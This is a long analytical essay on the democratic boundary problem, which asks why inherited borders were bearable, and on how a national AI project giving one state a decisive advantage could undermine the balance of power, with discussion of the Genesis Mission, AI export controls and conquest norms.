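# Why arbitrary democratic borders were bearable, and what a powerful national AI project would change

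## Why democracy cannot settle its own borders, and why inherited ones might still be bearable

The democratic boundary problem in political theory is the question of who should belong to the *demos*, the people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions. A demos can vote on its taxes, its wars and its constitution, but it has trouble voting on its own membership, because some people must already be entitled to vote before the voting can start. Wars, treaties, royal marriages and lines that colonial officials drew on maps have mostly settled membership by setting the borders of today's states. The people living in some of those states later won the right to govern themselves inside borders they had not chosen.

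Philosophers came to the puzzle late. The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great writers on democracy had almost entirely neglected it. According to *Democratic inclusion* (Bauböck, 2018), only critics of national self-determination had noticed the circularity before then. One of them, the lawyer Ivor Jennings, remarked in 1956 that the people cannot decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. The literature has grown a good deal since, but *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) finds no sign of agreement on a solution, or even on what the problem is.

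### A vote on who may vote

Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom, and a large minority of its people want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Even if everyone involved agreed to settle the matter by referendum, they would still have to decide who could vote in it.

If only Northern Ireland votes, the union with Britain probably survives. A LucidTalk poll in November 2026 found 46% for the union and 42% for a united Ireland, according to *Growing momentum towards United Ireland* (2026) in Phoblacht, a newspaper that campaigns for unity. That lead is thin, since the poll's margin of error was 2.3% (Slugger O'Toole, *Gradual growth in Irish unity support*, 2026). Other pollsters find a safer lead. The University of Liverpool's *Northern Ireland public opinion survey shows majority wish to remain in UK* (2026) reports an outright majority for staying and no movement towards change.

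Going by recent polls, Irish unity would win a vote of the whole island but lose one held only in Northern Ireland. *Support for Irish unification growing in Northern Ireland, poll finds* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that voters in Northern Ireland opposed unity by 48% to 34%, while almost two-thirds of voters in the Republic supported it. Because the Republic has more than two and a half times as many people as the North, a single island-wide count would put unity at around 56%, even if every undecided voter said no.

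If the whole United Kingdom votes, voters in Great Britain far outnumber those in Northern Ireland. *Polling on Northern Ireland leaving the UK. An unbreakable Union?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes an Ipsos poll in which four in ten people in Great Britain want Northern Ireland to stay, as many do not mind either way, and 16% want it to leave. The union would win comfortably, with much of the electorate indifferent.

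Gustaf Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018) uses the same case. An old-style unionist, he observes, would want a vote across the United Kingdom or in Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would call those boundaries a kind of international gerrymandering, chosen to fix the result. Both could be sincere democrats. People in Northern Ireland and the Republic voted on the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, while those in Great Britain were represented only by their government. Under that agreement, the Northern Ireland Secretary, a minister in London, decides whether to hold a poll on unity, as The Irish Times' *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?* (2026) explains.

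A preliminary vote cannot settle which of the three electorates should get the referendum, because that vote would need an electorate too, and the candidates would be the same three. A vote to settle that would need its own electorate, and so on without end. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, explains why this regress is a problem for democrats. Constituting a demos is itself a political act with wide effects, and democrats ordinarily hold that such acts need democratic approval. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article gave the boundary problem its usual name, concluded that it was "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory". Dahl agreed that democratic ideas yield no definitive answer.

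The economist Joseph Schumpeter would let every people define itself however it liked. Dahl thought this absurd. By Schumpeter's standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If that verdict is wrong, the idea of democracy must limit who can be left out. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, concludes that the circle is vicious only if democracy is treated as a bare procedure. Supporters of democracy also have reasons for wanting the procedure, such as the equal worth of persons, and those reasons may bear on who should be a member. The philosopher Robert Goodin also looked for a link between how democracies decide and who should decide.

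### Two principles of inclusion

Most attempts to say who belongs in the demos rely on one of two principles. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Under the *all-subjected principle*, the demos should include every adult subject to the government's binding decisions, which in the standard case means everyone who must obey its laws or face force. Dahl gave the classic wording of the first in 1970 and of the second in 1989.

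The all-affected and all-subjected principles both explain what was wrong with parliaments that made laws for women but gave them no vote. They seem to give different answers about a nuclear power station built just inside a state's border. The neighbours across the border share the risk, so the all-affected principle gives them a say, even though they are not bound by that state's laws. Miller prefers the all-subjected principle as a guide to who should vote, because laws backed by force shape a person's whole life and a vote offers some protection against domination. Being affected by a decision is often too weak a ground for a vote on it. Job candidates are affected more than anyone by a hiring decision, but nobody thinks they should sit on the hiring committee.

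Neither principle yields the states that exist. Under the all-affected principle, whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes, so Goodin proposed to count everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible ballot might affect, which is more or less everybody alive. A narrower reading avoids this, but, as Song objects, it requires a new electorate for every decision and leaves no permanent electorate. The all-subjected principle also extends beyond existing borders, because states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to foreigners abroad. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh adds that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, which would give those foreigners a claim to a say in them. Miller replies that a law most foreigners have never heard of does not shape their lives in the way that would justify a vote.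 He may well be right, but the principle still cannot determine where a border should go, because anyone who applies it must start from a state with a territory and then ask who lives under its laws. Everyone in Northern Ireland, for example, will live under laws made in London or in Dublin, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

A workable principle for deciding who belongs to a democracy may still be possible. Arrhenius rejects the pessimism of Whelan and Dahl. He separates democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, from the voting methods that approximate it, and an ideal can bear on membership without a prior vote. Perry's *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* defends a looser, pluralist version of the all-affected principle. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) denies that any general principle exists, because the right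 answer varies with the practice and the values at stake in it. Theuns raises the more practical problem that even a correct principle would need officials to apply it and rule on hard cases, and somebody would have to choose those officials. The field has not proved that agreement is impossible, but without agreement it is nearly as hard to tell whether today's borders have democratic credentials.

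### Who, where and about what

Most of this debate is about who gets a vote, which Miller thinks is only one of three parts of the problem. A democratic unit has a *constituency*, the people who take part in its decisions, a *domain*, where and to whom the decisions apply, and a *scope*, the range of issues it may decide. Oxford City Council can decide about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and it is far from obvious that this makes Oxford undemocratic. Perry uses nearly the same three categories, called membership, territory and jurisdiction, and like Miller holds that theorists should settle them together.

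In Miller's ideal case, a body of people makes decisions for the area that they and only they inhabit, on matters that are properly theirs. Where the people, the area and the matters don't line up, reformers can adjust any of the three. They could widen the franchise by giving the neighbours of the nuclear power station a vote. Two other remedies would not widen it. The two countries could merge, if neither could act any longer without seriously affecting the other, or they could take the siting of reactors near the border off both national agendas and give it to a joint body.

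Miller describes two responses if the choice of units still turns out to be largely arbitrary. The radical response is to keep every border permanently open to challenge, especially by the people it excludes. Miller worries that a demos constantly disputing its own membership cannot make coherent decisions over time. The conservative response is to keep existing units, particularly nation-states, on the ground that changing them would only replace one arbitrary choice with another.

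Miller rejects the conservative response too. People have redrawn borders in ways that helped democracy, typically when populations who found it hard to live as one people each gained a working government through federal division or secession. He sees no reason to think this process has ended. This is a good answer to anyone who believes all possible borders are equally arbitrary. It is less effective against a modest conservative, who can grant that some borders are plainly bad and still see no reason to prefer any one of the rest. Miller concedes that existing states have somewhat arbitrary shapes, even where he defends them for enclosing people who can live together as political equals.

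A larger gap in the conservative response is that it doesn't show that anyone can live with a border where it is. If every alternative is just as arbitrary, that only gives people a reason not to bother moving it.

### Arbitrary, tolerable, legitimate

In this report, a border is *arbitrary* if no democratic principle favors it over the alternatives, whatever its history. The term is not a criticism. Whether people tolerate an arbitrary choice depends on how much is at stake. Hardly anyone minds whether their country drives on the left or the right, because drivers lose nothing either way. A judge's coin toss between acquittal and twenty years in prison would be no more arbitrary, but nobody would accept it.

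An arrangement is *tolerable* when it is bearable enough that people can reasonably live with it. This is a lower bar than legitimacy, which is roughly a right to rule that gives people a duty to obey. The Irish Times polls contain a question that comes close to measuring it. In 2022, 32% of Protestants in Northern Ireland said they would find it "almost impossible to accept" a referendum that took them into a united Ireland. In the results published in February 2025 the figure was 20%. They had not been won over, since 82% would still vote against unity, but more of them could live with losing. A nationalist who has never accepted the partition of Ireland as rightful, and who pays taxes to London all the same, stands in much the same position on the other side. (Polls only record what people expect to put up with. People sometimes put up with things they should not have to, which is why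 the definition has "reasonably" in it.)

Whether people can tolerate a border also depends on the conditions around it, which can change even though the border's origins do not. A border that people have lived with for a century can become hard to bear without moving if the state behind it grows much stronger or if people can no longer leave.

### Two ways a border can go wrong

*Wrongful inclusion* binds people to a demos they should not be in, and *wrongful exclusion* denies a say to people who should have one. Song points out that, by the two principles, citizenship in modern states errs in both directions, because expatriates can keep their votes when the laws no longer affect them, while resident foreigners who live under the laws cannot vote. An expatriate's extra vote is a fairly minor problem, but wrongful inclusion in the sense used here is more serious because the people who suffer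 it have the wrong rulers.

Losing a vote is normally bearable because there will be another. Miller argues that over a series of decisions, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. More than half the voters win each time, so the average voter wins more than half the time. But if the same 60% win every vote, the average voter still wins 60% of the time, while the other 40% never win and have no influence despite having votes. A border that locks a group into that position does it lasting harm, which holding each election fairly does not repair.

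People outside a border face a different problem. They bear the harm from decisions made by politicians who don't need their support. Valentini, an Italian citizen then living in Britain, could not vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union or in that year's American presidential election. She could escape Brexit by moving to Germany, and eventually did, but she doubted that anyone on earth could escape a Trump presidency. The American result made her more anxious, yet she thought her exclusion from the British vote was the greater wrong, because Britain could easily have let long-term residents vote and was changing the terms on which she had come. Hers is one person's testimony, but it shows that the wrong of an exclusion can be separate from the harm it does. The wrong may depend on promises and on what was feasible, while the potential harm depends on how far the decision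 reaches and whether there is anywhere to go.

People can recognise that some inclusions and exclusions are clearly wrong, even without an agreed principle for fixing borders. Similarly, most people would call ten years in prison for a stolen loaf too harsh, though few could name the exactly correct sentence. Excluding women from the vote is wrong under both principles, and the permanent outvoting of a minority in Miller's case violates any serious idea of political equality. Many other borders fall between these clear mistakes, and nobody can rank them with confidence.

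### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in hand, the case for living with inherited borders runs as follows.

1. No agreed democratic principle fixes where borders should run.
2. A badly drawn border does harm, through wrongful inclusion or wrongful exclusion.
3. Four background conditions kept that harm limited: power was roughly balanced between states, many independent states existed, people could leave, and each state's decisions reached only so far.
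4. So people could live with the borders they inherited.
5. Where the conditions fail, this reason for living with inherited borders fails with them.

The conditions apply to different errors. Someone bound to the wrong demos can leave it if there are other states to go to. Someone shut out of a neighbour's decisions suffers less if those decisions mostly stop at the neighbour's border, and if no single state can impose its will on all the others. The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the easiest step to doubt because it is a claim about how the world was, and for whom. Some would add a fifth condition, the chance to redraw a border that has become unbearable.

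Step 5 is narrower than it may look, because one reason for accepting inherited borders can lapse while others remain. Song and Miller both value stable membership and the solidarity that develops within it, and neither benefit disappears as soon as one state becomes overwhelmingly strong. Theuns goes further and calls the boundary problem a category mistake. He argues that nobody founds a demos from nothing. Democrats take over an existing autocracy and give a share of power to the people already under its laws, and the new government is legitimate because it improves on what came before. If he is right, inherited borders have a defence that doesn't depend on the balance of power, but that defence justifies them only to the people inside, not to outsiders affected by the new democracy's decisions.

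No single author seems to have put forward the five steps as one argument. Whelan and Dahl supply the first, the writers on inclusion supply most of the second, and the conservative response supplies something like the fourth, but without the conditions that would support it. Bauböck comes closest to the whole argument. He treats boundaries as part of the "circumstances of democracy", the normal conditions under which democracy is both possible and necessary, and he asks readers to picture democratic citizenship always in a world that contains other polities. He argues that without boundaries nobody could exit, and that voice loses its force when exit is impossible. But he makes these points to explain what makes democracy work, and he rejects blind acceptance of whatever borders history produced. He does not claim that the same background made arbitrary borders bearable, or that losing it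 would make them less so.

Artificial intelligence gives the question of arbitrary borders some urgency. Some people propose that a very capable AI should serve the values of one nation's citizens, perhaps as those values would be after long reflection. Its designers would need to know whose values to count, and the obvious place to look is existing citizenship law, which reflects every accident of where the border was drawn. If the AI were one tool among many, in one state among many, this might matter no more than such accidents usually have. But if it gave that state power over everyone else, the border would determine whose values governed people who had never lived inside it. Two farmers on opposite sides of the Irish border now answer to different parliaments, and each can vote for one of them. If they were governed by an AI built to serve Americans, neither farmer's values would be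 among those it was designed to follow.

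## What a powerful national AI project would be

For an AI to serve one nation's citizens, some state would need the power to decide whom the AI served. A *national AI project* is an effort to build the most capable AI under the direction or effective control of one state. A project that several states ran jointly would not count. The state doesn't have to own the project, since a government can decide who may use a private company's product without owning any of the company. Ownership also isn't enough, since a government can own a laboratory and leave its scientists alone.

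### Four forms of control

In a *state-run project*, the government pays to train the models and owns them. The United States has no publicly known project like this, though people who otherwise agree on little support the idea. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) recalls that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the state should seize the AI companies, which he considers dangerous and increasingly entangled with the security services.

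Under *state licensing*, private laboratories build models with their own money but need the government's permission to release them. The government's power is mostly a veto, like that of a drug regulator, which can keep a drug off the market but leaves the company to pick which drug to develop.

A *favoured national company* gets contracts, data and protection from its government and gives the government influence over it in return. This arrangement is hard to tell apart from ordinary government purchasing until officials start turning away the company's rivals.

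In a *public science programme*, the state applies AI to its own research problems, often using models that companies have trained. Such a programme may give the state no control over the most capable models, so it is a national AI project only in a loose sense. A country can combine these forms.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the West should centralise its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They use "centralised" to mean that a single project does the large-scale training. So a national government could control AGI development without centralising it, for example by holding a veto over five competing companies.

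They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. A single project would hold more resources than any competitor does now. It would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to outsiders. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay attention to one project more easily than to several.

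Hadshar and Davidson are less certain about the expected benefits. Merging the Western projects would stop them racing each other, but it might prompt China to speed up. One project would probably be easier to guard against theft than several, but thieves would also try harder. Designers could write checks and balances into the project, but a government could drop such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it had enormous power.

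They acknowledge that they could be wrong if only a single project could keep its models safe from theft, or if China could not keep up, in which case a larger American lead would leave time to slow down and work on safety. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project, if that person thought it would be more careful.

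Forethought also disputes the common claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs tend to reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. A single project is harder to avoid if the leader uses AI to improve its own AI until it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Hadshar and Davidson would have outsiders oversee the leader and require it to share its technology. For example, it might have to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one.

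Competition between laboratories protects people outside the country because companies want foreign customers. That protection fails if one government can tell all the companies to stop selling abroad.

### How powerful it would have to be

A national AI project could make borders harder to live with if its AI can do most of a state's research, military planning and administration, and if that state has such AI well before others do. A better search engine would not have this effect. The state could use AI research to widen its lead, AI military planning to turn that lead into pressure on other states, and AI administration to act on a scale that its staff could never manage. If every state had equally good AI, governments might gain power over their own citizens but would not gain much over one another. How far one country could pull ahead is a question about the balance of power between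 states.

Some officials are already pursuing part of this. In a January 2026 memo, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026). Singh objects that the memo takes an AI arms race for granted, although nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning. The memo is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but much weaker evidence that any state has achieved it.

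### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme described as "national" is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its core task, according to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), is for the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific datasets into one AI platform. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies had joined and federal commitments had passed $5 billion by July 2026.

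The money goes to many teams. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 selections, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. Over 5,000 teams applied, and the winners must compete again for a second phase. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports scientists' concern that nine months is too short a trial for basic research. In October the department made 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. The new awards include a simulation of a fusion device and a database of RNA structures.

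Genesis is a public science programme, but companies supply much of its AI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies have pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits. Nvidia alone promised $1 billion. A critic at CAFE considers the programme closer to favouritism, because the government chooses its partners, opens federal data to them and settles the commercial terms afterwards. That is a reasonable worry about public money, but the government isn't favouring a single company, since the partners include direct rivals such as Nvidia and AMD, or OpenAI and Anthropic.

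One part of Genesis bears more directly on power between states. The White House list of research challenges includes using AI to design, test and certify conventional and nuclear weapon components faster. An AI that does this well adds to American military strength, whichever company trained it.

### Licensing by letter

The United States has moved furthest towards a national project through licensing, although its government denies that it licenses AI models. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

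Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't filter users by nationality in real time. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig say the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to more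 safeguards.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a de facto licence. Adam Conner, who wrote it, makes the same case in the legal journal Lawfare, so the two articles count as one opinion. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes a shift towards licensing.

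The defence is that OpenAI agreed to a request, and that the order rules out licensing. Conner's argument is more convincing, because a request puts more pressure on a company when the government has just taken a competitor's best products off the market. Outsiders can't check the rules either. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

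The government controlled who could use Anthropic's models, but it did not tell Anthropic what to build or take the models for itself. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations while the public was still waiting for access. This was a small and very brief case of a state having access to AI that most people lacked.

The order also sorted people by citizenship. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices in California would have lost access to a model she helped build, while an American with no connection to the company was entitled to keep it. The Commerce Department needed a quick way to decide who could have access, and it used citizenship, which existing borders already defined. Cody doubts that such a ban could have lasted, since users could find comparable capabilities elsewhere. If he is right, a veto over one company's models is much less useful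 to a state whose lead is small.

### A task force in Washington and a national team in China

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a committee called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries also belong to it, and it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force trains no models, so it fits none of the four forms, though it could recommend any of them. A few days before the announcement, the heads of the AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to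 police themselves, which suggests that the administration was not about to take the companies over.

China offers clearer examples of some of these forms. In 2017 its science ministry applied the favoured-company form to several companies, naming them to a "national team" and giving each a field to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Since 2023, China has had a mandatory form of licensing, under which companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI that could sway opinion. The nearest match to Genesis is the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, in which the government made scientific research one of its main areas for using AI. None of these is a single state-run effort to build AGI, and private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot develop some of China's most capable models.

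### The Manhattan Project comparison

American officials often compare the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Trump's order describes the Genesis Mission as comparable to it in urgency and ambition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. In February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

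Gibbons thinks the comparison misdirects policy. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, whereas the heads of a few companies decide whether to release AI models that malicious users might one day use against millions of people. But she finds the analogy useful as a warning about leaving so much to one person. The June episode complicates her contrast because it showed that the government can overrule a company's CEO within a day.

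The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a column that appeared in Arabic translation, that the real difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is who pays and who profits. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by the technology companies' own cash and then by Wall Street. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. That is nearly $100 billion a year, about twenty times everything the government had committed to Genesis by July 2026. A commentary in the South China Morning Post concludes that the American state has gone from owner to tenant, but this comparison understates the state's power, since it can still order a shutdown with one letter.

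*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, finds that comparisons with nuclear technology can still inform AI policy, even where the technologies differ a great deal. But people who expect a national AI project to look like Los Alamos, with one secret laboratory and one owner, may miss a project that takes another form. A state could instead gain control piece by piece, through a veto at one department and computing deals at another, while private investors kept paying for the models.

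## A rough balance of power between states

Of the four conditions that may have made inherited borders bearable, a national AI project would most obviously strain the balance of power. A *rough balance of power* exists when no single state can impose its will on all the others. The strongest state may be able to push around any one neighbour, but the balance holds as long as enough of the others could join together to stop it.

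A rough balance of power doesn't require the states to be equal. A shareholder with 40% of a company's votes is far more powerful than any of the hundred people who hold the rest, but still loses whenever enough of them vote together. It doesn't require peace either, since states have often gone to war to keep a balance. In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume approved of Britain's resistance to France, but thought that more than half of Britain's wars with France, and all of its public debt, owed more to British overzealousness than to its neighbours' ambition.

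### What people without a vote get from it

Suppose a large country wants to dam a river that flows into a smaller country. The farmers downstream have no vote on the dam. But if their government, or a third country willing to help, can close a port to the large country's ships, the large country has to offer something in return, such as money or a guaranteed flow of water. If nobody can resist the large country, the farmers depend on its goodwill.

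Hume found this idea in the ancient world. Hiero, the king of Syracuse, was an ally of Rome, but he sent help to Rome's rival Carthage when its own soldiers rebelled. The Greek historian Polybius, whom Hume quotes, explained that Hiero wanted Carthage to survive so that Rome could not do whatever it liked. Polybius added that no state should become strong enough "to incapacitate the neighbouring states from defending their rights against it". Syracuse was much weaker than Rome or Carthage, but while both survived, each had a reason to want its friendship.

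Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit would add that the strong state's good behaviour isn't enough. In their sense, one party *dominates* another if it can interfere with the other at will, even if it never does. A slave is dominated even by a kind master, and a country that stays independent only because its neighbour has a generous president has no protection against the next president. A balance of power limits what the strong state can do, whatever it wants. Outsiders would likewise need some way to hold even a well-intentioned AI project to its promises.

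Republicans usually want people to control the power over them through elections and courts, which a balance of power between states can't provide. The farmers downstream get only a bargain, and its terms depend on how much trouble their government could cause.

### How balances fail

Rome conquered its neighbours one after another without meeting the general alliance that Hume thought its conquests should have provoked. In his telling, the neighbours could have resisted if they had combined, but each had more immediate quarrels. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral while Rome and Carthage fought for mastery of the known world, and joined the Carthaginian general Hannibal only when he was winning. King Massinissa of Numidia, in North Africa, fought on Rome's side. Hume believed that a simple treaty between Massinissa and Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa.

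According to the standard theory of the balance of power, states band together against any power that threatens to dominate them, so no power dominates for long. Scholars developed this theory to explain modern Europe, and most of their evidence came from there. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests it on eight cases from other times and places, including Assyria, ancient India, China before its unification and the Americas before 1800. The usual outcome in these cases was hegemony, which the book defines as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

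Balancing can fail for several reasons. Every state benefits when one of them stops a rising power, so each would rather leave the work to another. States may not know which of several rising powers is the real danger. The rising power can also buy off some of its opponents, and reforms that would help a weaker state catch up often threaten powerful people inside that state.

These eight cases are good evidence against the idea that a balance of power restores itself. But we can't estimate from them how likely a modern balance is to fail, and none of these kings had to worry about nuclear weapons. Europe's balance also had outside help, because Russia or the United States could intervene from the edge when a state at the centre grew too strong. Today's system covers the whole world, so no outside power could do the same.

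AI could weaken two of the historical limits on empire. Empires grew larger when their rulers got better at governing distant places, and AI administrators could make that much easier. Weaker states also had time to copy the leader's weapons and methods. If AI speeds up the leader's research, its rivals may still be copying one advance when the leader makes the next.

### American predominance after 1991

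After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no rival of similar strength, and the other large powers did not ally against it. Kaufman and colleagues quote the French foreign minister as saying in 1999 that all of France's foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq, and the United States invaded anyway. If most people could live with their borders during this period, perhaps a balance of power was never what made borders bearable.

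Scholars disagree about how lopsided the world still is. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply*, argue that it is still closer to having one great power than two or several, citing America's military, economy, technology companies and alliances. A critical response published by the Cato Institute agrees that the United States is the strongest country but finds that Brooks and Wohlforth's own measures suggest the one-power era is over.

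Even if the United States was the only great power, it could not overrule everyone. It could not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and after twenty years of war it could not keep the Taliban out of Kabul. So a rough balance, as defined here, survived, but it did little to protect Iraq, because the states that objected to the invasion were unwilling to fight over it. The period of American dominance therefore supports a modest version of the condition, in which a balance protects people only as far as somebody is willing to act on their behalf.

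### Why weak states survive

Around the world, states disappeared often between 1816 and 1945, even though nineteenth-century European statesmen talked constantly about a balance of power that should have kept weak states fairly safe. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By that count, one state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so the same rate per state would mean one death every year today.

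A balance can even help to destroy a state. Between 1772 and 1795, Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves. Because each took a share, the partition upset the balance between them less than a conquest by one of them would have. Poland was destroyed even though no single power could dominate Europe. Fazal finds that states between two rivals were especially likely to die. Hiero could benefit from two strong neighbours because they were competing, whereas Poland's neighbours had agreed on how to divide it.

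The conquest of whole states became rare after 1945. One of three competing explanations is that the two superpowers balanced each other. This can't be the full explanation, because conquest did not return to its old rate when the United States became predominant after 1991.

Nuclear deterrence is another possible explanation. It explains well why nobody tries to conquer France, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and many of the others have no nuclear-armed ally. Those unprotected states may have benefited indirectly, because nuclear weapons made the great powers more afraid of any war that could spread. But nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. A coalition drove Iraq, which had none, out of Kuwait in 1991, but no coalition has gone to war to drive nuclear-armed Russia out of Ukraine.

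The third explanation is a *norm against conquest*, a shared rule, contained in the United Nations Charter, that states may not take one another's territory by force. The political scientist Mark Zacher argued that liberal democracies came to see conquest as a cause of major wars and a violation of people's right to govern themselves. Fazal also stresses self-interest, because some states had all the land they wanted and others feared punishment.

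Even when states follow this rule, it protects borders better than it protects self-government. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier regime, but took no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, apart from claiming some disputed islands. Borders barely changed, but foreign invaders had chosen both countries' rulers. A state with overwhelmingly powerful AI could also replace another country's government without changing its borders.

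Researchers also disagree about how much the norm achieved. Dan Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to conquer whole states had declined, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had recognised. He suspects that states have become more reluctant to risk war, but not to take land. His later book covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), he finds that states now usually seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war over it.

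In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Douglas Lemke reports that when he looked only at the developing world, he could not reproduce the finding that the norm had made state death rarer. Deaths did decline among what he calls territorial contenders, which hold territory without being recognised as states, though a norm between recognised states shouldn't protect them. Even so, according to a summary from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, his book's findings are more consistent with a society of states that follows rules than with realism, the theory that puts power first.

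The norm against conquest probably helped some states, but it may depend on the distribution of power. In *State Death*, Fazal argues that the United States imposed the norm on the world, and warns that violent state death could return if American power or preferences changed. There are signs of such a change. In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro describe President Trump's threats to use force over territorial claims as a challenge to a principle that dates to 1928. In RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal adds that other powers may be tempted into wars of conquest if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, particularly if the transfer wins international recognition.

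The United States has been the norm's main enforcer, and it is also one of the two countries most likely to lead in AI. The norm would be a weak restraint on an American national AI project, because other states rely on the United States to enforce it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

If one state gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the rough balance of power would by definition end. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone. Although people usually imagine a state using the advantage to win a war, this country could come to dominate without attacking anybody, and so without breaking the norm against conquest.

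Davidson's first argument is about faster-than-exponential growth. In recent history, national economies have doubled roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. AGI could change this because, if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more workers, which it can't do today. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more of them, so the growth rate would rise as the economy grew. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

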